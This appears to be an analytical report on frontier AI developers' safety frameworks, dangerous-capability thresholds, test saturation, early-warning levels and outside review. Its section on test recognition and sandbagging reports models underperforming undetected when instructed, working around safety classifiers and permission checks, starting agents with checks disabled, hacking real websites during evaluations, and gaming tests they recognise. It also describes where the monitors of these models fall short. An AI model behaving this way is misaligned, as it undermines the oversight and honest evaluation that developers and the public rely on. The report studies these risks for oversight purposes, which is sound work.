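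CoBench can understate or overstate a model's abilities. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which lowers that model's score and probably exaggerates any later model's lead over it. CoBench also tests only whether a model can diagnose problems that someone has already solved, which leaves out much of what researchers do, including choosing which problems to work on. A model could therefore score above 85% and still be unable to replace the staff, and CoBench would then stop being useful for the same reason as the tests before it.

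Anthropic also looked for acceleration directly by tracking its models on a combined index of capabilities. Its Opus models followed the trend from earlier progress. The Mythos models were several months ahead of that trend, but Anthropic believed that AI-driven research had not caused the jump. Model 2 was only 1.5 points further on, which Mowshowitz put at about a month of ordinary progress. Mowshowitz found the steady trend hard to reconcile with how much AI seemed to be doing, and suggested that progress might be getting harder at the same time, which would hide AI's effect. The July revision had just excluded acceleration offset in this way from the threshold.

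Anthropic's data on its own work also gives some reason for doubt. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Mowshowitz noted from the August Risk Report that substantial numbers of engineers had begun to say that models might fully replace junior employees within several months. Only five of 16 had initially given a worrying answer about Opus 4.6. By August, Anthropic no longer had an AI R&D-4 threshold, which would have been much harder to rule out than in February.

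Neither fact shows that a model has met the current threshold, since writing most of the code is different from deciding what to build. Anthropic has also explained that a doubling of progress would be only an early warning. The most serious scenario it considers is an effective scale-up of 1,000 to 10 billion times in a single year, and 81 times is less than a tenth of the low end. The threshold is therefore cautious about the runaway scenario, but it does not address METR's concern that progress could become dangerous at a smaller acceleration, because the policy has no lower threshold that would prompt preparation.

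Anthropic has since reached the same finding for newer models. It judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research and not close to substituting for Anthropic's researchers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, reports that the model is well below the company's human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research is in line with current trends. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 were consistent with these findings.

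### Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons.

Anthropic had changed its definition of CB-2 three months earlier, on 26 May. The February threat model concerned damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new definition, a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to making such weapons. According to Anthropic's footnotes, this means that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use the model to do what would require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available.

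Anthropic's one-line explanation was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold is now easier to reach in one respect, because a weapon needs only the potential for consequences comparable to COVID-19's, but it is also narrower, because only help that replaces a specialist counts. Mowshowitz thought this was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that scenario. The new wording poorly covers, for example, a model that might make a weapon easier to obtain by speeding up many ordinary steps for a team that already had a specialist. The threshold is clearer than before because testers can ask specialists whether a model could do their job, but it is clearer partly because it leaves out harder cases.

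Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from automated tests and from experts who worked with the model. One automated test required it to model and design RNA sequences, and another to predict whether the protein shells of a virus used in gene therapy would package their contents properly. But the finding depended mostly on the experts. Specialists and non-specialists tried to plan a weapon with the model. They found that it lacked strategic judgement, did not produce ideas at an expert's level and gave poorly calibrated technical advice. These weaknesses mean that the model cannot replace a world-leading specialist, if such a specialist would need all three abilities.

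A group of independent reviewers examined the published evidence and agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they objected that the conclusion rested on so few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few, one person's view of what counts as good judgement could decide the result. Expert exercises also take time, and developers have less of it as releases speed up. The reviewers found no new automated test for CB-2 in Anthropic's publications after 28 May 2026.

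The reviewers also suspected poor elicitation in the RNA test. People had up to two or three hours to do the task, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens. A million tokens cost $50 at Anthropic's prices, and the reviewers put a suitable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that people received two to ten times the model's resources. The comparison is rough because the model also had free use of the processor, but the concern is reasonable. AISI found that models show abilities with larger token budgets that they don't show with smaller ones, and the model had not reached the top of the scale on this test. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how the score changes as the budget rises.

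The reviewers were most troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outside testers access for other risks, including the automation of AI research. They suggested that an outside group could review the unpublished evidence and ask questions, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Because the reviewers worked from what Anthropic had chosen to publish, their agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence than it may appear.

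Comparison with an earlier model can also support a negative finding. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, so it applied the safeguards it already used for Claude Opus 4.8. This saves time when the new model is weaker in the relevant field. But the new finding can be no more certain than the old one, and any mistake about Mythos 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

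### OpenAI's ratings for self-improvement

OpenAI rated its models below High in AI self-improvement for a long time before it rated one High. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex below High in self-improvement, though it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity. Of the two GPT-6.2 models it released in November, it rated only Astra High in self-improvement.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic explicitly excluded this kind of help to individual researchers from its threshold. A model that doubled every researcher's output might well be High at OpenAI but fall far short of Anthropic's threshold, so the companies' different findings do not mean that OpenAI's model is better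 at AI research than Anthropic's.

Anthropic's threshold falls between OpenAI's two levels. OpenAI's Critical level requires either an AI research scientist better than any human or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In Anthropic's terms, five times the usual pace would turn a nine-fold annual gain into a 59,000-fold one (9⁵).

A company can cross OpenAI's lower threshold and still have time to prepare, which is an advantage, but the only preparation the framework then requires is security controls.

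### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Developers then have to decide what a high score means. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards in a simulated influence campaign, and the model scored in the range the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and the targets were simulated people.

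That reading is sensible for a single test. But a developer that applies it to a set of tests will treat each failure as evidence that the model is safe and ignore each pass. As the model improves and passes more tests, the developer's stated confidence will fall while its finding stays the same. This is roughly what happened to Anthropic's findings on AI research between February and August. The company could avoid this by stating in advance how low its confidence can fall before it no longer rules out that a model has crossed the threshold.

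Replacing saturated tests takes a lot of work, and the replacements may become saturated too. CoBench uses problems that took Anthropic staff time to solve, and it leaves out those Mythos Preview could already solve. As models improve, fewer problems are suitable, and those that remain are less typical of everyday research.

### Models that recognise a test or fail on purpose

A test can also miss an ability because the model recognises that it is being tested and acts differently, or because it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a greater problem for negative findings than for positive ones, since a model can easily fail on purpose but Astra could not have faked a working attack on a browser.

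A continuation of the earlier calculation shows how much this matters. As before, experts put the odds of danger at 1 to 4 and need to lower them to 1 to 50. A failed test is enough if harmless models always fail it and a dangerous model fails it only 8% of the time. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model would fail on purpose without anyone noticing. Its total chance of failing becomes

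0.20 + 0.80 × 0.08 ≈ 0.26

and the failed test lowers the odds only to about 1 to 15. Even a perfect test, which a dangerous model could fail only on purpose, would lower them no further than 1 to 20. To reach 1 to 50 with a perfect test, the developer has to be confident that the chance of undetected sandbagging is no more than 8%. Better tests cannot make up for doubt about whether the model is trying.

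Some of the 2026 evidence concerns whether models could hide an ability. OpenAI got GPT-6 Astra to underperform undetected by instructing it to evade monitors. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These findings show that undetected sandbagging is possible, but not that either model does it unprompted.

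Evidence about what models do of their own accord is more reassuring, though less complete. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no sandbagging and no long-term strategic deception. It did find the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model did these things to finish the user's task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't directly measure whether a model could automate research or design a weapon.

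A finding of no sandbagging is also only as informative as the search for it. Mowshowitz reviewed the August Risk Report's account of Anthropic's monitoring. AI monitors read logs of internal use, and staff review about 50 of the most suspicious cases a week. A filtering stage reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of the tested categories it also discarded most of the real problems. The monitors skip steps in which the model uses no tools. Mowshowitz also recalled that Anthropic had given models unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. The company found out only through a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. The incidents were misbehaviour in cybersecurity tests, and they led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. They show that unexpected behaviour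 during tests can go unnoticed for a long time, though they are not evidence that any model hid an ability.

Test awareness is hard to measure. Developers usually count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Anthropic found that a version of Opus 4.6 with fewer refusals mentioned tests less often than the ordinary version, which tended to mention them when refusing. It expected both versions to recognise tests equally well. This matters for capability findings because developers run many dangerous-capability tests on versions with reduced refusals. OpenAI similarly says that it measures only the reasoning about graders and monitors that Astra writes down. Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, so a low count is weaker evidence of low awareness than it was for Sol.

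Anthropic researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating. According to Mowshowitz, it cheated significantly less on impossible coding tasks when the instructions presented them as a test for cheating, and it often explained in its reasoning that not cheating was the desired behaviour. The version without this training cheated about as often either way. The experiment shows that training can produce a model that works out what a test is for and gives the answer it thinks its testers want. It does not show that ordinary models lower their scores on weapons or research tests, because the researchers had deliberately trained this model to seek high scores and were measuring its honesty.

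Long use by many people offers some protection against sandbagging, because a model that hid its research ability would have to do so for every employee on every project. Mowshowitz accepts that conscious sandbagging would probably be discovered over time, but thinks that models already underperform somewhat for lack of motivation. That kind of underperformance would leave no plan in the model's reasoning for a monitor to find, and staff could easily mistake it for a limit on what the model can do.

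## Early-warning lines at Google DeepMind and practice at other developers

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its main thresholds. A model that reaches an alert threshold may still be short of the dangerous level, but close enough that a later version could get there before the next full round of testing. Anthropic's policy has no similar lower level that would require the company to prepare as its models approach the threshold for automating AI research.

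### Critical levels and the alerts below them

Google DeepMind defines a Critical Capability Level by tracing the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of abilities it would need. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five of these levels. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with high-impact cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. The other two concern AI that substantially speeds up AI progress and AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

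Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first general release, and fully assesses later versions only if they are materially more capable. The gap between an alert threshold and the critical level therefore has to be at least as large as the gain a model might make between two full assessments, plus a margin for abilities the testers failed to draw out. If progress speeds up, staff may test more often or move the alert threshold.

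When a model sets off an alert, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and write a response plan. Most plans apply safeguards. If staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may instead reset the alert threshold. Google DeepMind (2024) originally planned to apply safeguards whenever a model passed the early-warning tests. The added assessment avoids unneeded safeguards when the alert threshold is badly set, but it also lets the company change the threshold after one of its own models has crossed it. The framework does not commit Google DeepMind to announcing such a change.

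If a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind must write a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept it before the model's general release.

### The alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. The company had already assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Deep Think differed enough from it that staff ran the full set of tests. At the time, a model reached the critical CBRN level if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

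Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes four kinds of evidence. Deep Think scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on three public sets of multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry. Staff shuffled the answer options over 100 runs to average out lucky guesses. The tests were designed to rule out dangerous capability, so high scores could not show that the model was dangerous.

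Specialists also graded written answers to biological, radiological and nuclear questions, some of which only an experienced scientist would think to ask. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed than its predecessors', and some were potentially usable, but they did not consistently get an attacker past all the difficult steps. Google DeepMind had no internal test of this kind for chemistry and relied on outside testers instead. In their interim results, Deep Think planned better and gave some specific, usable help, but it also made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

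The most influential evidence came from eight internal and seven external experts, who worked through whole attacks as a person with few resources might attempt them. Google DeepMind then asked them how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attacker was to succeed without the model, but they estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. This exercise and the model's general abilities were the main reasons for the alert.

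Fifteen informed opinions are a reasonable basis for an alert but would be a weak basis for finding that the model had reached the critical level. The experts' disagreement about an unaided attacker's chance of success matters because one who puts it at 1 in 1,000 and another who puts it at 1 in 20 can both say that the model doubles it, while describing very different dangers. Google DeepMind published neither the estimates nor the result that would count as an alert, so readers can tell that the evidence crossed the alert line but not by how much. It also withheld its detailed threat models to prevent misuse.

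Google DeepMind's procedure next called for further study, and the company said it needed more study before it could decide whether Deep Think had reached the critical level. In the meantime, because it could not rule this out, it released the model with measures to block dangerous answers and with limits on use. An automated system flagged suspicious conversations for review by people, including weapons specialists, and staff could close abusive accounts. This review happened after the conversation, but Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, expected a weapon-maker to need many exchanges, which would give reviewers time to notice. The company's protection of the model's weights already met the standard for the critical level. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed an internal safety case before launch.

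Deep Think therefore received an alert and a precautionary designation together. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent had received similar designations earlier that year. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind later reached a firm conclusion. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) reports that further analysis confirmed Deep Think was below the critical level.

Google DeepMind had meanwhile changed its definition of the critical CBRN level. Since September 2025, a model reaches that level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, in a set of reference scenarios, to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company did not specify in its Deep Think announcement which definition it used in the analysis. The later report also has a formal category for the uncertain outcome, "cannot rule out being at the CCL". Models in this category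 require safeguards, and the category includes a margin for the limits of the tests.

### Findings from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4

| Date | Model | Domain | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyberattacks | Reached | Not reached |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN weapons | Reached | Could not rule out; later found not reached |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyberattacks | Reached | Not reached |
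| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | CBRN weapons | Not reached | Not reached |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Cyberattacks | Reached | Not reached |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | AI research | Not reached | Not reached |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyberattacks | Reached | Not reached |

Deep Think set off the CBRN alert, but Gemini 3 Pro did not, even though it did better on a set of laboratory questions and about as well on virology. Google DeepMind attributes the difference to its new definition of the threshold, which it considers better calibrated to real harm. It also had evidence from outside testers, who found that Gemini 3 Pro saved trained people time but gave people with less training little help and sometimes made them do worse. The company also considered early results from a laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently the one Hong and colleagues later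 published. The finding that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold is plausible, and Google DeepMind kept the safeguards in place anyway. But because the company changed the definition weeks after an alert, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the risk fell or only the definition changed.

In cybersecurity, Google DeepMind used a definition in 2025 that required a model to cut the cost or resources of a major attack by a factor of ten or more. To estimate such savings, staff studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. They divided each into seven phases and asked specialists what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. A tenfold saving is a demanding standard. Suppose AI cannot help with a phase that makes up a share *s* of the cost. Even if every other phase became free, the attack would still cost *s* of the original amount,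 so

largest possible cost reduction = 1 ÷ *s*

If that phase accounts for 20% of the cost, the largest possible reduction is fivefold, and the model stays below the level no matter how well it hacks. Since September 2025, the definition has required only "sufficient uplift" for severe additional harm, without specifying a number.

Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges on Google DeepMind's main hacking test. Three and a half months later, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 on what appears to be the same set. These results show how far below a critical level an alert may need to be set. If, for illustration, the critical level were solving all 12 and each model could solve seven more than the last, the alert would have to be set at five or lower. With an alert at six, one model could solve five without triggering it and the next could solve all 12.

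Google DeepMind then used 13 harder challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. That supports a finding that the model was below the critical level, but a score of zero gives little indication of how far below. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro but, according to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, it still did not provide the uplift required for the critical level. By then, Google's leading models were normally under a cyber alert, so an alert did little to distinguish one from another.

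Gemini 4 Argon followed in the autumn of 2026. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind concluded that AI research had not significantly accelerated end to end, though AI was automating some parts of the work. That conclusion would keep Argon below the critical level for accelerating AI progress. Google DeepMind counts its own rate of progress as evidence in this field because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into using AI for AI research than it does. The same argument would not work for weapons or hacking, where an attacker might try much harder than the company's testers.

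Google gave Argon first to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). The company said the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. Defenders also got the newer Gemini 4 Carbon first (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Restricting access this way is a safeguard, but it doesn't establish that a model has reached a critical level.

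The framework also lets Google DeepMind skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers if an internal body would accept the risk even if the model had reached a critical level. On 23 November, more than three weeks after Carbon's launch, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed Argon but not Carbon.

### Which mistakes each method makes likelier

If an alert leads only to more assessment, a dangerous model can stay under ordinary protections while staff study it. A precautionary designation avoids that mistake but is more likely to put costly safeguards on a harmless model.

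A developer might defend waiting on the ground that the extra assessment will be short. The decision rule from the Opus 4 case does not support this. Suppose losses build up evenly over time and the assessment takes a fraction *t* of the period over which the developer measures *C* and *H*. Going without safeguards has an expected loss of *p* × *H* × *t*, and using them has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C* × *t*. Safeguards are the better choice when

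*p* × *H* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *C* × *t*

A shorter assessment reduces the loss from either mistake in the same proportion, so *t* cancels and the developer should apply safeguards at the same probability as before, *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*). In practice, safeguards also cost something to set up, which favours waiting if the assessment will take only a few days. But the weights could be stolen during the assessment and the developer could not get them back afterwards, so the risk of theft favours protecting them immediately.

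Alerts are most useful before a model is dangerous, because they give staff time to build safeguards. Anthropic took a similar precaution informally when it decided, before it had any test results, to put the successor to Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-3. Google DeepMind has responded cautiously to its alerts so far, with safeguards for both CBRN and cyber alerts. But its framework also lets it respond to an alert by resetting the early-warning line, so the protection depends on the company continuing to act cautiously.

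### Proposals for graded warnings

Adding levels could make the change from "not reached" to "reached" less abrupt. Google DeepMind has added Tracked Capability Levels for models that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. An alert is a forecast that a model may soon reach a critical level, whereas a model at a tracked level already poses a risk. When a model reaches a tracked level, Google DeepMind has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not have to write a safety case. The framework does not define the boundary between significant and severe harm in terms of deaths or damage.

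The framework has two tracked levels so far. The CBRN level adds protection below the critical one. The other covers a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind used almost exactly the same wording for a critical level in 2025, so this tracked level is essentially an earlier critical level moved down. The earlier framework also had a higher level for models that could undermine control even while people monitored their outputs, which has no direct equivalent in version 3.1.

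*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, treats the tracked levels as an improvement but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. Vague wording makes this worse. The 2025 definition for AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, while the current one refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Extra levels give less warning if a company has wide discretion to decide when a model has reached each one.

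Closely spaced levels also require precise measurements. On the narrower reading of its margin of error, Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 gave an uplift ratio between 1.8 and 3.6. If a framework had divided the scale at 2, 3 and 4, that result would have been consistent with three of its four levels. Graded levels would work better with large automated tests than with small human trials. They would be most useful if developers decided before testing a model what action each level would trigger.

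### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

These four companies' frameworks look more alike than their published findings. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all twelve frameworks, including these four, cover accountability and policy updates. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the tests that companies had published by July 2025. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI published its model's scores alongside human results and gave the model's rating under its framework. Meta said experts had designed tests for Llama 4 and tried to get dangerous help from it, but published no details or figures. The comparison found no biology or chemistry tests for xAI's Grok 3.

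Anthropic published quantitative results from dozens of hacking challenges but had no formal cybersecurity threshold to compare them with.

xAI has since published more. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) follows a risk policy built around malicious use and loss of control. By April 2026, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company was assessing dangerous abilities separately from the model's behaviour, with methods and results for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

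The numerical criteria that Amazon's staff used in the study by Gupta and colleagues could make findings easier to compare across models. Microsoft's four grades could do the same if the company publishes the evidence behind each grade.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, finds the documentation stronger where readers can connect a model's tested ability to the threshold, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision to release. Google DeepMind's documentation for Deep Think lets readers make most of these connections, but Meta's documentation for Llama 4 gives no test results to compare with a threshold.

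## Who makes the decision and who outside the company checks it

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether the company has assessed its models' dangers well enough. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes that decision. Neither company needs the consent of anyone outside it. Anthropic's published policy requires the board's approval in one situation, and OpenAI's doesn't require it in any.

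### Inside the companies

Anthropic sets out its procedure in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report covering its released models and some internal ones. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with releasing or developing the models. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them.

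Once they have approved the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with their decision and the internal comments. The board and the Trust can therefore see any internal objections, but under the policy they normally have no vote.

The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The extra check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find the argument easy to believe. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people under scrutiny may decide whether the exception applies.

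Many findings about individual models come out between Risk Reports, as the one on Claude Mythos 5.1 did, and the policy is less detailed about these. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions, and Anthropic regularly briefs the Trust on its capability tests. The company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed, it has 30 days to publish one.

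At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. Under the company's April 2025 framework, leadership can reject the group's advice or act without it, and the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members and the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Members serve one-year terms, so leadership could decline to reappoint someone who often disagrees.

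OpenAI's board can reverse decisions by the company's leadership or order a different course, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. But the framework does not require leadership to wait for the board, even when a model is Critical. OpenAI released Astra two days after finding that the model had reached Critical. That would have left the board little time to object, though the directors may well have followed the case since early August.

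The equivalent body at Google DeepMind is the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think before its launch. Google DeepMind's rule is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect, because an internal body must accept the safety case before the general release of a model at a critical level. It is less clear who could overrule that body, or when the board of Google's parent company would hear of a dispute.

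### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic has to commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if it has concluded that a model in the report crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the company. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that a report is significantly redacted.

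The first condition is much harder to meet. A model that reaches either of the chemical and biological weapons thresholds does not trigger a compulsory review, however much Anthropic redacts. Neither does a model for which the company cannot rule out the research threshold. The officers who decide whether a model has crossed that threshold therefore also decide whether anyone has to check their finding. Anthropic could remove this conflict by requiring review whenever it cannot rule out the research threshold.

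The Trust is a partial remedy. Since 29 April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of all or part of a report, and it must approve the reviewers. But the review may be private, so the public might never learn what the reviewers thought.

In a compulsory review, Anthropic would send the outside reviewers its report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, redacting only what the law or the protection of its legal rights requires. It would ask them for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers would assess the reasoning, state their disagreements and judge whether the redactions in the public version hide anything important. They could publish anything except confidential information. But the chief executive would already have approved the report by the time they received it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider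 a report, and may later require this.

Employees are supposed to be another check on redactions, since those who have read the full report can object if the public version misleads. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share the unredacted report with all staff who held regular clearance. Now it has to share it with at least 200 employees, and the rest get a lightly redacted version. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review does not examine whether its conclusions were right.

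At OpenAI, outside review is optional throughout. If the company decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. OpenAI has often used outside testers, including Irregular and SecureBio, but a tester can measure a model's hacking ability without reviewing the Capabilities Report on which OpenAI bases its rating.

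### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic has accepted more outside review than its policy requires. The first extra review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the risk that a model would take harmful actions on its own. Four more followed in 2026.

| Published | Subject | What METR could use | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low |
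| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other material | Disagreed about how sensitive the alignment tests were |
| May 2026 | Automated research, Opus 4.6 | Survey questions and other unpublished material | Agreed on the risk but found the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, models of July 2026 | Internal Risk Report only | Agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
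| November 2026 | Automated research, models of July 2026 | Private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Agreed on the risk but found it plausible that the threshold had been crossed |

These reviews can change what a company writes. During the March review, Anthropic revised its sabotage report, and METR (2026) reviewed both versions.

The October review covered misalignment. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that the risk from its models was low. It considered the models unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, expected the misbehaviour it knew about to do little harm, and thought severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic judged that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also had Claude review this assessment and gave the result its own section. A model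 may well spot a gap in an argument, but its approval is weak evidence that people can trust it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The argument from limited ability weakens as models become more capable, so Anthropic may soon need a different argument for the same rating.

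Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

For this review, METR saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. To its credit, Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. But the power to veto makes the whole set of published reviews harder to interpret, because outsiders would not know about a review that a company had stopped.

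### The disputed finding on automated research

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

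The first results under high access appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research, contrary to the finding Anthropic had published in August.

Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of its report than in the public one, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the public version, it described the acceleration from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2", which is below the threshold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from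 one of the company's leading indicators.

With the nine-fold ordinary year from Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would give

9^1.97 ≈ 76

against 81 for a full doubling. If the indicator measures progress as the policy defines it, Anthropic was only about 6% short of the line. No forecast of AI progress is precise enough to separate 76 from 81, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

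In August 2026 Anthropic considered it plausible that its models had crossed the research threshold but still published a negative finding. Faced with similar uncertainty in biology, it had instead put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. A positive finding on the research threshold would have brought its planned measures into effect, including comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour, and ambitious research projects on security. It would also have met the first condition for compulsory outside review.

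METR's conclusion is also hard to check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety reason, since publishing better research methods might hasten the danger the threshold is meant to catch. But an estimate just below two doesn't reveal any methods, and Anthropic let METR discuss the figures in November, so it probably could have published them in August.

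### SecureBio and the weapons findings

Outside reviewers need private access even more in biology, because some of the evidence could help an attacker. When SecureBio reviewed one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports, it had access to the unpublished data behind the risk finding and received answers to its follow-up questions. It could then publish its own conclusions without releasing the data.

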